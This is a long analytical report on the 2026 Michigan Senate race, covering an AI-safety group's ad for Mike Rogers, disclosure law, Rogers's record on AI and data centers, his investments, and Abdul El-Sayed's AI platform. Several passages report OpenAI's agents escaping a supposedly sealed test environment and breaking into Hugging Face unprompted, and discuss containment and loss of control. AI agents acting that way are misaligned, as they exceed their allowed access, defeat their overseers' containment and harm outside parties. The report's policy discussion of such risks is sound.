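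An accurate contrast would therefore have to be about remedies. ABF could have truthfully told voters that El-Sayed wanted to pause AI development, while Rogers wanted it to continue with federal safeguards. It could also have offered the opinion that a pause would help China or that public ownership would work badly. But it would have been false to claim that El-Sayed ignored the danger. An argument about remedies is more likely given that ABF had launched ads four days earlier against Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, who also wanted stricter limits on AI than ABF did.

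Attacking a pause carried some risk because the Politico poll had found more support for a pause than for continued development. An ad that opened with the fear that AI was moving too fast and then criticized El-Sayed for wanting to slow it down could have persuaded some viewers to vote for him. ABF may have kept the ad positive and put the criticism elsewhere to avoid this, but that is speculation.

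### Whether the ad asked for votes

ABF announced the campaign 46 days before the election, within the 60-day period in which television ads that name a federal candidate can count as electioneering communications. The Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision allows corporations, including nonprofits, to pay for such ads and for ads that openly ask for votes, provided they act independently of the candidates. The classification therefore affects what ABF had to report but not whether it could run the ad.

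The five points include no instruction to vote for Rogers or against El-Sayed. Under the narrow test, the ad would be an issue ad unless its closing line contains one.

Under its broader test, whether a reasonable person could see the ad only as an election appeal, the FEC considers the whole ad, with limited attention to its context, including how close the election is. Three features of ABF's ad point toward advocacy:

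- Rogers held no office. A group can ask viewers to call a sitting senator about a bill, but in September 2026 Rogers had no vote to cast on one.
- His years as chairman are a qualification. They say little about the merits of an AI law and a good deal about his fitness for the Senate.
- The promise looks ahead. AI safety could become a priority for Senator Rogers only if Michigan elected him.

A 2007 Supreme Court case shows why these features matter. Wisconsin Right to Life, an anti-abortion group, had run ads asking people to tell their two senators to oppose the filibuster of judicial nominees. The Court held that these were issue ads because they urged viewers to contact officials about a matter before the Senate, did not mention an election or a candidacy, and took no position on either senator's character or qualifications. ABF's ad also discusses a public issue, but it praises a candidate's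 credentials and future conduct.

ABF would still have a reasonable defense. An advocacy group may want to praise a politician for a policy so that others will adopt it, and someone can support a national security framework without voting for Rogers. FEC commissioners have disagreed for years about how far the broader test reaches, and at least four must vote to pursue a violation. Other ads in the race were more clearly advocacy. SLF PAC, a Republican super PAC, called El-Sayed "a DANGEROUS choice for the Senate" in an ad collected in Semblen's *Michigan Senate 2026* (2026), which tracks the race's advertising. On the five points alone, ABF's ad looks like advocacy under the broader test, but a closing line asking viewers to thank Rogers or support a particular bill would make the case much closer.

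Michigan Democrats were already in a similar dispute with another group, the conservative nonprofit Senate Opportunity Fund, over a streaming television ad that sent viewers to Rogers's campaign website. The state party complained to the FEC that the group had broken a disclosure rule, arguing that its ads "cannot be interpreted as anything other than advocacy" to elect Rogers. Campaign finance experts thought the ad could break the law, according to NOTUS's *Michigan Democrats Allege ‘Dark Money’ Group Violated TV Ad Rules*. Directing people to a campaign site is stronger evidence of advocacy than praising a policy. The case is relevant to ABF mainly because the ad was streamed. Online ads are exempt from the rules on electioneering communications, so whether a streaming ad counts as express advocacy can determine whether a group has to report it to the FEC at all.

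An ad's category also affects which donors a group must name. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that the FEC had required too little disclosure from nonprofits that make independent expenditures. Such a group must now name people who gave more than $200 to influence federal elections, even if they did not earmark the money for a particular ad. The rule for electioneering communications covers only donors who gave specifically to fund such ads, so a group that wants to keep its donors' names private has a reason to avoid asking for votes.

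AI companies' allies have divided the work in the same way. Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports the industry, spends on elections and discloses its donors, while its nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, runs issue ads and does not have to name its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). ABF opposes much of what that network wants, but if it is also a 501(c)(4), it had the same options.

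### What the ad cost

The label "seven-figure" doesn't specify the exact sum, when the ads ran or how ABF divided the money between television, radio and the internet. ABF could have given a full account, as AFP Action, the super PAC of the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, did two weeks later when it announced its own seven-figure campaign for Rogers. *AFP Action Launches $5.78M Media Campaign in Michigan* (Zurdosky, 2026) reports that the group began running the ads on October 1 and would continue until Election Day.

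| Medium | AFP Action's spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cable television | $3 million | 52% |
| Digital and internet-connected television | $2.28 million | 39% |
| Radio | $500,000 | 9% |

The division matters more for a nonprofit than for a super PAC, which has to report its spending either way. If ABF had bought the same mix of issue ads, it would have had to report the $3.5 million for cable and radio as electioneering communications, but not the $2.28 million for digital ads.

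Several kinds of record could give ABF's actual figures. An FEC report of an independent expenditure lists each payment's date, amount and purpose, and the candidate it supports or opposes. A report of electioneering communications also lists payments and dates, but doesn't say whether they were for or against a candidate. This difference affects spending totals for the race. By November 2, outside groups had reported spending $50.7 million for Rogers and $153.3 million against El-Sayed, according to Semblen. The first figure would include ABF's ads if the group reported them as independent expenditures for Rogers. Both figures would probably exclude the ads if ABF treated them as issue ads.

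Broadcasters' records are useful whichever category ABF chose. Federal rules require television and radio stations to keep an online public file of orders for ads about candidates and national political issues, including prices, dates and the names of the sponsor's executives or directors. Cable and satellite companies keep similar files. For ads on websites and streaming services, the best source is usually the platform's own archive, if it has one, though such archives often give spending only as a range.

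## Mike Rogers on AI risk: from "fearmongering" to a national security framework

Mike Rogers joked in March about people who feared AI, six months before ABF praised him for taking it seriously. He mostly supported faster development in the months between, so his September call for a national security framework was a real change of emphasis. The size of that change depends on what he meant by the joke and what he wanted the framework to do.

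### The remarks at Oakland University

On March 17, 2026, Rogers spoke to the College Republicans at Oakland University, in the Detroit suburbs. *Mike Rogers falls for AI hoax seconds after dismissing tech fears* is the main account, and quotes audio obtained by Heartland Signal, a progressive news site in Chicago. The site published the article in June or July, while Democrats were still choosing his opponent. Its choice of extracts may be unfriendly, but the article quotes Rogers at enough length to make his meaning fairly clear.

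Rogers said he was "in a company right now that uses A.I." He told the students he was sure people were terrifying them with the idea that AI would kill them, take their jobs and stuff them "in a trunk". Then he said, "Oh man, the fearmongering of all of that A.I. stuff."

Rogers was joking with a friendly audience. The story's subheading fairly paraphrases him as telling the students not to worry about AI. He gave no reason for thinking the fears were exaggerated, and he grouped very different ones together, since a student can worry about finding a first job without believing that AI will kill anyone.

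Seconds later he asked whether the students had seen a video of "completely autonomous" Chinese soldiers. He described armored robots running a combat course "pretty well", and joked that human soldiers would shoot at their legs first. "But what scared me is how advanced they were," he said.

The video was fake. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle had examined it and found deformed hands and objects merging into each other, which are common faults in AI-generated video. Philipp Cachee, a ballistics expert, told Deutsche Welle that the rifles failed to eject shells in at least two places and that one robot loaded an empty magazine. He concluded that the footage was "almost certainly" AI-generated. Rogers also reposted the video on LinkedIn in March, a month after Deutsche Welle published its findings. His campaign did not immediately respond to Heartland Signal's request for comment.

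Heartland Signal presents the episode as Rogers laughing at AI and then being fooled by it. That is embarrassing for a former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, but his two remarks don't contradict each other. He laughed at the idea that AI itself would harm ordinary Americans, but was frightened of what the Chinese army might do with it. That fear had some basis. The robots in the video resembled those of Unitree, a Chinese company that sells its products for civilian use, and in May 2025 the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party alleged that Unitree had taken part in Chinese military programs.

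Michigan Democratic Party spokesman Joey Hannum responded by accusing Rogers of ignoring the cost of living and of getting rich off industries he used to regulate. He did not accuse Rogers of being careless about AI, a charge Democrats apparently saw little to gain from before the Hugging Face break-in.

### Support for AI in the spring and early summer

Rogers's fullest written statement from this period supported the White House's AI framework. Rogers for Senate's *ROGERS APPLAUDS WHITE HOUSE AI FRAMEWORK* is undated, but it calls the framework "new", and the administration released one on March 20. If he meant that one, he probably issued the statement within days of the Oakland University event. It was online by June 10.

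In the statement, Rogers credited AI with better medical care, manufacturing and farming. The only safeguards he mentioned were for children online. "The choice is simple: lead the charge or fall behind," he said. He did not name an agency, a test or a penalty, and he did not mention state laws or the risk that a model might behave in ways its developer had not intended.

By June, reporters were comparing the Senate candidates on AI. The Detroit radio station WJR interviewed Lauren Gibbons of Bridge Michigan, a nonprofit news site, about their positions. In WJR's *Where Do Michigan Senate Candidates Stand on AI?* (2026), published on June 17, Gibbons placed Rogers closest to the industry:

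| Candidate | Position in June 2026, as Gibbons described it |
|---|---|
| Mike Rogers (R) | More supportive of AI development; shared Trump's aim of leading the world in AI; wanted Michigan to be a center of AI infrastructure |
| Haley Stevens (D) and Mallory McMorrow (D) | Some regulation and job protections, but no public ownership |
| Abdul El-Sayed (D) | Partial public ownership of AI data centers, which the government would regulate as utilities |

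This is a reporter's summary with no quotations from Rogers, but his campaign described him similarly. Rogers for Senate's *MIKE ROGERS TALKS AFFORDABILITY, EDUCATION WHILE HIS OPPONENTS RACE TO THE LEFT*, a release online by June 22, quotes a local CBS report that he wanted Michigan "at the forefront of technology like artificial intelligence".

At other times, the campaign treated worries about AI more seriously. By June 1 it had announced a six-figure streaming ad about bringing shop class back to high schools. According to Rogers for Senate's *TEAM ROGERS ANNOUNCES NEW AD ON INVESTING IN SKILLED TRADES*, young people would train for jobs that "won't be consumed by AI or stolen by China". In March, Rogers had mocked the fear of job loss, among other AI fears. His remedy was to steer students into trades that AI could not easily take over, and it placed no requirements on AI companies.

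Before the summer, Rogers saw AI's risks mainly in China and in the job market, and he thought the American AI industry needed encouragement.

### What the September statement committed him to

ABF's ad relies on a statement Rogers made in September, several weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The ad reduces it to a call for a "national security framework on AI". That phrase indicates the kind of danger he had in mind, but it doesn't specify any measures or even whom to regulate.

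The answer could be the few American companies that build frontier models, the businesses that use those models in sensitive places such as power plants, or foreign suppliers. Rogers's Huawei investigation points toward foreign suppliers, while the Hugging Face incident points toward American developers.

The choice of agency is just as open, since the bills before Congress pointed to three different departments. An intelligence agency would have the most expertise in foreign threats and hacking. But it could also classify its findings, so the public and rival developers might not learn that a model had failed a test.

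The tests could cover two different problems. One is misuse, such as a criminal or a foreign government using a model to attack a hospital or design a weapon. The other is loss of control, in which the model does harm that nobody asked for. Evaluators can learn something about both by measuring a model's hacking skill. But they would also have to watch how it behaves when it meets an obstacle, since OpenAI had not told its agents to break into Hugging Face. A framework concerned only with America's enemies would not cover loss of control.

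Rogers's statement supporting the White House plan doesn't indicate whether companies would face penalties, and the word "framework" doesn't imply any. Without penalties, a company could ignore the rules and face little beyond bad publicity.

Rogers had backed a White House that wanted Congress to override state AI laws, which suggests he may have wanted that too. If he meant the same thing in September, companies might have ended up with fewer duties than before. A California law that took effect in January 2026 already requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A federal law that replaced it with voluntary cooperation would apply nationwide and arguably address security, but it would be weaker. It would also violate ABF's rule of "no preemption without protection".

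On AI, Rogers had been clear only that he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. Some safeguards would serve that aim. Requiring developers to protect their models from theft, for instance, would make Americans safer and also make it harder for China to catch up by stealing them. Other safeguards would involve a trade-off, because a company that has to wait for test results before releasing a model may lose time to a Chinese rival. "National security" can justify either requiring such tests or not requiring them, so the phrase doesn't show which Rogers would have chosen.

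### The FRONTIER Act and Todd Young's request

Rogers had plenty of proposals to support. By September 14, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. One of the more developed was the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would introduce audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on July 23 in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

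In a transparency report, a developer describes its safety practices and what it knows about its models' dangers, while in an audit, an auditor checks whether the developer does what it describes. Reports are cheaper and reveal less to competitors, but a company can leave out what it would rather not discuss. Audits are harder to evade if the auditor is independent and has enough access.

The bill's sponsors took it from a larger package, the Great American AI Act, so much of it probably predates the Hugging Face incident. The package appears to be the one Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed on June 4. That proposal would also have written existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Separating the oversight provisions let members support audits without voting on the rest of the package.

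Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported on August 24 that after the break-in, House Democrat Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia wanted to add rules to the bill on containment, meaning measures that keep an AI system inside the environment where its developer is running it. He also wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. Containment was the most direct response to the July incident, in which OpenAI's supposedly sealed test environment turned out to have a way out.

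Rogers took no position on audits, transparency reports or containment in his White House statement, and the ad's phrase could cover all of them or none. His past is weak evidence both for and against his supporting such measures. Transparency reports would suit him best, since they resemble the information sharing in CISPA, his cybersecurity bill. A mandatory audit would go further than anything in CISPA because it would let outsiders judge a company's work. He might have accepted that for a technology he considered a security threat, but he did not commit himself to it by praising the White House plan. The three-year suspension of state laws was the part of the June package closest to his earlier position.

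Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, made a much more modest request. On September 24, six days after ABF announced its Michigan campaign, Young wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. He asked for formal discussions between the National Security Council, AI developers and cybersecurity experts to help officials better understand the threats, according to *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026). The council coordinates security policy for the president, and Rubio had been acting as national security adviser since 2025, which is presumably why Young wrote to him. Young warned that attackers using AI could target hospitals and electric grids.

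Young's plan fits the phrase "national security framework" better than the FRONTIER Act does. It puts the security agencies at the center and relies on companies to share information, much as CISPA did. It also needs no new law. But talks alone would not oblige a developer to change anything or to hold back a model that its own staff considered dangerous. Rogers made his September statement before Young sent the letter, so he could not respond to it there.

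Other Republicans took a similar line that fall. By mid-October, Mike Rounds of South Dakota had joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in writing to two senior officials, including Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of a White House Task Force for Super Intelligence. The senators urged a comprehensive approach to AI safety and to AI's growing threat to cybersecurity, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. A Republican could therefore call for more attention to AI's dangers and stay on decent terms with the administration, especially if he spoke about hackers and infrastructure.

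### Trump's posts and the October appearances

Trump's "hoax" posts of September 14 put Rogers in an awkward position, but the conflict was smaller than it looks. Trump rejected a slowdown and mocked the fear that superintelligence might threaten human existence, but he did not reject a role for the government. CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* reports that he promised a new body of that name around the same time. Rogers could support a security framework without endorsing a slowdown or saying anything about extinction.

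It is unclear whether he ever answered the posts directly. He had an early chance to on September 15, when FOX 2 Detroit held a forum for the Senate candidates, but Semblen lists Rogers as having declined and El-Sayed as taking part. Campaigns usually settle such invitations well in advance, so his absence was probably unrelated to what Trump had posted the day before.

The clearest sign that Rogers disagreed with Trump came on October 20, when he and El-Sayed spoke separately at the Detroit Economic Club and took questions on policy. Solis (2026), in *Rogers, El-Sayed outline differing approaches to tariffs and AI*, reported that both candidates thought AI could be dangerous without federal guardrails. That view is hard to reconcile with Trump's written claim that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and even harder to reconcile with Rogers's joke in March. Many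 of the business leaders in the audience had reason to dislike new regulation, so Rogers was not simply telling them what they wanted to hear.

The candidates met the next evening for their final debate, on the Detroit station WXYZ. *Michigan Senate debate recap* (Kast and Falconer, 2026) summarizes it as a clash over tariffs, Iran and each candidate's political associations. AI was evidently not one of the main disputes, though the moderators may have asked about it. A month earlier, ABF had told voters that AI safety would be one of Rogers's top priorities, and a televised debate 13 days before the election would have been a good opportunity for him to show it.

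### Conviction or campaign strategy

The charitable explanation is that events over the summer changed Rogers's mind. In March, warnings about AI agents acting on their own were mostly predictions. By September, a large group of agents had attacked another company, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was asking for a slowdown. Rogers also knew hacking well, having spent much of his time as chairman on it. Plenty of people who weren't running for office changed their minds in the same months, including Amodei.

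This explanation also requires Rogers to have changed his mind less than the word "fearmongering" suggests. He was already afraid of military AI in March, even if his evidence was fake, and he could have come to see AI agents as another security threat. That would explain why he asked for a security framework and left public ownership and limits on the pace of development to others.

The timing fits less well. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21, and Rogers's best-known comment on AI policy in the following month was about data centers. On August 20 he told reporters that Michigan should probably "take a pause" on building them and answer people's questions. *Republican Mike Rogers backs Michigan data center moratorium* (Cama, 2026) reported that he wanted a state measure, not a national ban. He was responding to local opposition to construction, which has little to do with whether an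 AI model is safe.

The evidence for an electoral motive is broader. The Washington Examiner's *Mike Rogers backs data center moratorium* (2026) described Rogers as the latest of several Republicans to criticize the spread of AI infrastructure ahead of the midterms. He made those remarks on the day he launched his group of Democratic supporters, and Bridge Michigan noted that he had been reaching out to Democrats since the primaries. Polls showed that most voters in both parties saw some danger in AI, so a call for safeguards could attract Democrats without alienating many of his own supporters.

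On tariffs, as on AI, Rogers moved away from Trump on the point that bothered Michigan voters most and kept the rest of his position. He had long defended Trump's tariffs and did not immediately oppose those on Canada, a vital trading partner for Michigan's car industry. Trump announced an additional 50% tariff on Canadian goods in the summer, and it took effect in August. In early October, Rogers called for an end to the "tariff war" with Canada. At the Economic Club, he still praised other tariffs for bringing car production back to the United States, according to *Mike Rogers, Abdul El-Sayed pitch competing economic visions* (Gibbons, 2026).

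Rogers was also a cautious candidate who preferred local issues and avoided national controversies. When Semafor asked him before the August primary how he would vote on Senate measures condemning Trump's tariffs, he answered, "I don't know." He said he had heard "hardly anything" from voters about the war with Iran. He did speak up about AI in September, however, which suggests that he had come to see it as a safe subject, or even a useful one.

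The electoral explanation is therefore somewhat better supported, mainly because the shift on AI was one of several moves toward the center between August and October. Rogers may still have been sincere. The events that would have worried a former Intelligence chairman also worried voters, and a candidate can believe in a popular position he adopts. Support for a specific and unpopular measure would have been better evidence of conviction. Backing mandatory audits over the industry's objections, for example, would have risked donations and a quarrel with the White House. Calling for a framework with no stated requirements carried little such risk.

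## Mike Rogers on data centers, and his AI-related investments

Rogers changed his position on data centers more abruptly than his position on AI risk. In July he was looking for ways to make them acceptable to host towns, but on August 20 he called on Michigan to stop new ones for a year. That month his opponent's campaign was telling voters that he had investments in the industry.

### Why data centers became a Michigan issue

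Data centers are buildings full of computers, and the largest ones train and run AI models. Michigan became a destination for developers after the state created new tax breaks on data center equipment in 2025, Davidson reported in *Michigan lawmakers, local officials and residents renew push* (2026). The best-known project is a $16 billion campus for OpenAI and the software company Oracle in Saline Township, near Ann Arbor. It would use about 25% as much electricity as the utility DTE currently supplies, enough for roughly 1.1 million homes, according to WKAR (2026).

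Many residents fear that they will pay for this. A utility that builds power plants and lines for one huge customer can try to recover the cost through everyone's rates, and if that customer leaves early, the others may have to cover the remaining cost. But Mallory McMorrow, a Democratic state senator who had also run for the US Senate seat, argued in Michigan Public's *New data center regulations proposed in the Michigan Senate* (2026) that if companies such as OpenAI and Oracle pay for their own power connections, they help bring new generation onto the grid, which benefits everyone.

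The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, replies that data centers alone are not to blame for higher rates. That is a fairly modest defense, because data centers can still raise bills even though utilities also spend heavily on fuel and on replacing old lines.

Water is another worry, because many data centers use it for cooling. A third is local control. In 2025 the Saline Township board refused to rezone farmland for the campus. The developer and the landowners sued, and within weeks the township settled and let the project go ahead. Other communities tried to write their rules before a developer arrived. WKAR found that at least 25 had temporary bans in force by late February 2026, and Lansing, the state capital, adopted one in July.

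Polls found majorities against data centers however the question was put:

| Poll | Who answered | Opposed to data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Emerson College, April | Likely Michigan primary voters | 55%, in or near their community |
| August poll | Likely Michigan voters | 62%, in the state |
| New York Times/Siena, September | Likely voters nationwide | 61% at least somewhat, in the United States |

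The first figure comes from Barn Raiser's *Data Centers Divide Democrats in Michigan Primary*, the second from Allnutt (2026), in *El-Sayed, Rogers face voter opposition to data centers in crucial Senate race*, and the third from Lesniewski. The questions differ too much for the figures to show a trend. The Emerson poll also found that 63% of likely Democratic primary voters were opposed, compared with 45% of likely Republican primary voters. This gap gave Rogers, a Republican, more reason to turn against data centers in the general election than in the primary.

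The August 4 primaries gave him another reason. At least 14 candidates from both parties who opposed data centers beat candidates who favored them, according to Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers*.

### From local choice to a moratorium

The White House AI framework that Rogers endorsed in March included plans to speed up federal permits for data centers. By July he was talking more about the people who would live near them. *Michigan Senate primary puts data center politics to the test* (Cama, 2026) describes an interview with the Detroit station WXYZ in which Rogers said that communities should decide for themselves and that the law should protect them from higher electric bills. He wanted to use the tax revenue from a data center to reduce nearby owners' property taxes, and to bar towns from spending it on new projects. People willing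 to "put up with one of these things", he said, "ought to have direct benefit".

This plan for compensating neighbors assumed that many data centers would be built. When he called for a pause on August 20, he told the Detroit News that he meant a one-year moratorium in Michigan, not a federal ban. He said the state needed "stronger guardrails" to protect community control and water, prevent price increases and stop "pay-to-play schemes".

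Both of Rogers's positions included local control, but they conflict. His July position would have let a willing town approve a data center, which a statewide moratorium would prevent. He also said the pause should last "until we establish a fair, transparent approval process", which leaves open what would happen if the year ended before the state agreed on one.

Rogers announced the change just after the national party's Senate campaign committee circulated a memo warning about Ohio, where former Senator Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, was attacking Republican Senator Jon Husted over data centers. The memo called them "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", according to The Bulwark's *Politicians Suddenly Notice Everybody Hates Data Centers*. Newsweek's *Republicans Turn on Data Centers After GOP Warns of Election Risk* (2026) reported that Tom Barrett, a Republican congressman from Michigan,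 responded by attacking "big tech billionaires" and introducing a bill to preserve local control. The memo may have prompted Rogers, but he had enough reason to change his position without it, since the chair of his own state party, Jim Runestad, had proposed a one-year moratorium in June.

Cama called the new position "a massive shift" that separated Rogers from most of his party and even from many Democrats. It also left him close to El-Sayed, who had by then endorsed local and state moratoriums but not a federal one, according to E&E News' *Data center foes win big in Tuesday's primaries*. El-Sayed responded on X with a raised-eyebrow emoji. When Vice President JD Vance visited Michigan in September, El-Sayed's campaign, Abdul for Senate, said in *JD Vance Comes To Michigan To Push Data Centers For Mike Rogers* (2026) that Rogers was "only out for himself, for Donald Trump, and for Big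 Tech."

Some free-market conservatives thought the whole backlash was mistaken. Five days after Rogers's announcement, the Mackinac Center's *Michigan legislators consider a variety of proposals, many bad, on data centers* (2026) argued that concerns were "overblown" and that people underestimate what data centers contribute to medicine, manufacturing and local revenue.

### Who could impose a moratorium

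Rogers was asking for a statewide moratorium, which he could not enact as a U.S. senator. It would normally require a state law, passed by both chambers of the Michigan legislature and signed by the governor. Democrats controlled the state Senate and Republicans the House, so either party could block it.

A bipartisan group in the House already wanted to stop the state's environment department and local governments from issuing permits for data centers until April 1, 2027, Planet Detroit reported. Three Senate bills from Sen. Jim Runestad would have halted all data center projects for a year while the state studied their effects on electric rates and the environment, according to his *Runestad introduces legislation to create a 365-day moratorium*. A separate Senate package, which McMorrow supported, would have regulated data centers without pausing them. Governor Gretchen Whitmer, a Democrat,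 had asked developers to sign a voluntary pledge to pay for electrical upgrades and protect water supplies.

A governor can sometimes pause data center projects by executive order. On July 14, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order imposing a one-year moratorium on data centers with peak demand above 50 megawatts, according to a summary by the North Dakota Legislature. Whether Michigan's governor could do the same depends on Michigan law. Cities and townships can also pause projects within their borders.

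A US senator has no vote in the Michigan legislature. Congress could restrict data centers directly, but the Supreme Court has held that it cannot order a state legislature to pass a law, and Rogers had ruled out a federal ban. As a senator, he could only have used his prominence to pressure state officials. His promise was weaker still because the winner would take office in January 2027, about three months before the pause in the House bills was due to end. Rogers did have some influence as a candidate, since Republicans controlled one chamber and their party chair agreed with him.

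A moratorium would also have done nothing about the dangers in ABF's ad. It would restrict where companies can build data centers, but it would not require anyone to test a model or keep an agent contained. OpenAI's agents could have broken into Hugging Face from a data center in any state. Likewise, a federal audit of frontier models would not change household electric bills. A nationwide halt to construction might eventually slow AI development by limiting computing power, but a pause in Michigan alone would mostly send developers elsewhere.

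Voters do not necessarily separate data centers from AI safeguards. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* argues that people use data centers to express wider worries about AI, because a local permit is much easier to fight than a technology company's plans. Rogers had also used the word "guardrails" about water and electricity four weeks before ABF praised him on AI, and someone who remembered that remark could easily have thought the ad was continuing the same message. However, the ad did not mention data centers, so his reversal on them neither confirms nor refutes what ABF said about him.

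### What Rogers owned

In August The Lever, an investigative news site, reported that Rogers held between $1.7 million and $2.6 million in companies that stood to gain from technology-friendly policies and faster permits for AI projects. Rogers's campaign did not respond to The Lever's request for comment. The Michigan Democratic Party's *New Report*, a partisan page, reproduces long extracts from the article under a headline saying that he "stands to make a fortune".

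The figures come from the financial disclosure that every Senate candidate has to file. The form asks for the value of each asset as a range, such as $15,001 to $50,000 or $100,001 to $250,000, and it covers a spouse's assets as well. Anyone who wants a total has to add up the bottoms of the ranges and then the tops. The Lever named these holdings, some of which belong to Rogers and some possibly to his wife, Kristi Clemens Rogers:

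| Holding | Business | Connection to AI or data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Blackstone Real Estate Income Trust ($100,001 to $250,000) | Property investment | Data centers are 29% of its portfolio |
| Qualys, NowSecure and Constella Intelligence | Cybersecurity | Use AI in their businesses |
| D-Wave Quantum | Quantum computing | Uses AI in its business |
| Forgepoint Capital, and two of its funds | Venture capital | Has invested in at least 49 companies that use AI |

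The Lever's total of $1.7 million to $2.6 million is hard to reconcile with the form, so the upper figure is uncertain. The top of nearly every range on the form is at least double the bottom, so a list with a minimum of $1.7 million should have a maximum of about $3.4 million or more. The form lets a candidate report an asset belonging only to a spouse as "over $1,000,000", with no upper limit. If The Lever counted such an asset as exactly $1 million, that could explain the discrepancy, and the true total could exceed $2.6 million. The Lever may instead have had exact values for some holdings.

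Most of this money was not in data centers. The clearest link is the Blackstone trust, which Allnutt also reported. If Rogers's stake mirrors the trust's portfolio, about $29,000 to $72,500 of it was in data centers. The other companies might benefit if AI grows, but a cybersecurity firm that uses AI, for example, gains little from faster building permits in Michigan.

El-Sayed's campaign overstated the connection. Abdul for Senate's *ICYMI* (2026) describes the trust as helping to develop the Saline Township campus, but The Lever attributed that role to Blackstone, which manages the trust. Blackstone has more than $1.3 trillion in assets across many funds, according to Bank of America's (2026) release on the project's financing, so owning part of one fund does not by itself mean owning part of the campus.

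The campaign also claimed that Rogers had raised "over $150,000" from donors with ties to data centers. The Lever reported $148,000, a total that also included donors with investments in AI. Seven Blackstone executives gave $34,500 of it, and the cryptocurrency investors Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss together gave $14,000, the legal maximum for two people. Wealthy investors have many reasons to support a Republican, so these donations are weak evidence of what the donors wanted from him on AI.

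Still, voters had a fair reason to ask about the investments, because Rogers had supported faster permitting while he owned part of a trust that was buying data centers. His later call for a moratorium went only slightly against that interest, since the trust invests well beyond Michigan. El-Sayed's holdings were limited to mutual funds, Allnutt reported, so he could raise the subject safely. But Rogers was hardly unusual. NOTUS's *Politicians' Investments in Data Centers Could Add Up to a Political Liability* describes other officials and candidates with financial ties to the industry.

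### Forgepoint and the security framework

Rogers's work for Forgepoint bears more directly on ABF's ad than his stake in the Blackstone trust does. He joined the firm's advisory council months after leaving Congress in 2015, when the firm was called Trident Capital Cybersecurity, and he was still a board adviser in 2026. His wife also sat on the council. His 2024 disclosure listed private stock in several AI-related companies that Forgepoint backed, but his latest one does not.

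Cybersecurity firms would probably sell more if a national security framework required AI developers to protect their models from theft, or hospitals and power companies to defend themselves against AI-assisted hacking. So Rogers had a possible financial interest in the kind of policy ABF praised him for supporting. That interest may not have influenced him, since he worked on hacking in Congress years before he joined the firm. None of the companies The Lever named builds frontier models, so its report does not show that he would have lost money if Congress had regulated those models strictly.

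Forgepoint also belongs to the National Venture Capital Association, which wrote to Senate leader John Thune in June 2025 in support of a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation, the measure ABF's founders had come together to defeat. This connection gave ABF a good reason to ask Rogers where he stood on state AI laws before it spent at least $1 million praising him, even though a firm does not agree with everything its trade association does and an adviser to the firm has even less say in the association's actions.

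## Abdul El-Sayed on AI: public ownership, a pause and a safety agency

When ABF announced its Michigan ads on September 18, El-Sayed already had a 22-point AI platform and a set of conditions for data centers, and he had called for a pause in AI development nine days earlier. He did not explain how the pause would work until October 13, too late for ABF to have taken it into account.

### Conditions for data centers

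El-Sayed began with data centers in January 2026. Under his "terms of engagement", developers and utilities would sign binding agreements to keep electric rates down and the supply reliable, according to Bridge Michigan. They would also commit to using closed-loop cooling, which reuses the same water, and to following Michigan's clean energy laws. But following those laws might not achieve much. Planet Detroit (2026) pointed out that the state's climate law lets fossil fuel plants keep running if there is a capacity shortage, which data centers could cause.

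He meant the terms as a guide for townships and a model for federal law, because small townships are often unprepared to bargain with large companies. He told Planet Detroit that Congress was unlikely to pass such a law until Trump left office. His later, much more drastic proposals are at least as unlikely to pass before then.

Sanders had proposed a national halt to construction in a bill with Ocasio-Cortez, but El-Sayed did not ask for one. In June he told Bridge Michigan that companies would keep looking for sites even under a moratorium, and that towns needed the federal government to "set a floor". By early August he had endorsed local and state moratoriums, but later that month Cama reported that El-Sayed still relied on strict standards and had not joined other progressives in seeking a large-scale moratorium.

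### The June platform

El-Sayed's June platform, AI Under Democracy, would put the companies that build frontier AI under public control. It would require each of them to become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against profit (Abdul for U.S. Senate, *First, Do No Harm*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already have that legal form. Under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies register, only shareholders can sue to enforce the public purpose, so the legal form alone would change little.

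The board seats would change much more, because the public would appoint or elect half of each company's directors plus one, enough to stop a release or dismiss a chief executive. The platform leaves open whether the president, Congress or the voters would choose them. If the president did, Trump would have picked the majority on every frontier company's board.

Under El-Sayed's proposal, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would have to sell their controlling interests in frontier AI. Google and Meta build models in-house, so they would have to spin off those divisions. El-Sayed also cites Google's and Amazon's holdings in Anthropic as examples of the problem, but those are minority stakes, so a rule about controlling interests might not cover them.

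El-Sayed adopted Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% in their own stock, and the returns would fund a yearly dividend for every American. Sanders wanted the government to have as many board seats as the other shareholders, so that it could block harmful decisions. El-Sayed would add one more public seat, so that the public directors could also pass decisions on their own. His campaign, Abdul for U.S. Senate, claimed in *Dr. Abdul El-Sayed Announces AI Policy Platform* (2026) that he was the first to propose public control of AI.

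He also proposed a tax on automation, charged per "worker-equivalent", to pay for retraining, longer unemployment benefits and wage insurance. The platform has no method for counting worker-equivalents, which would be difficult when a company simply hires fewer people.

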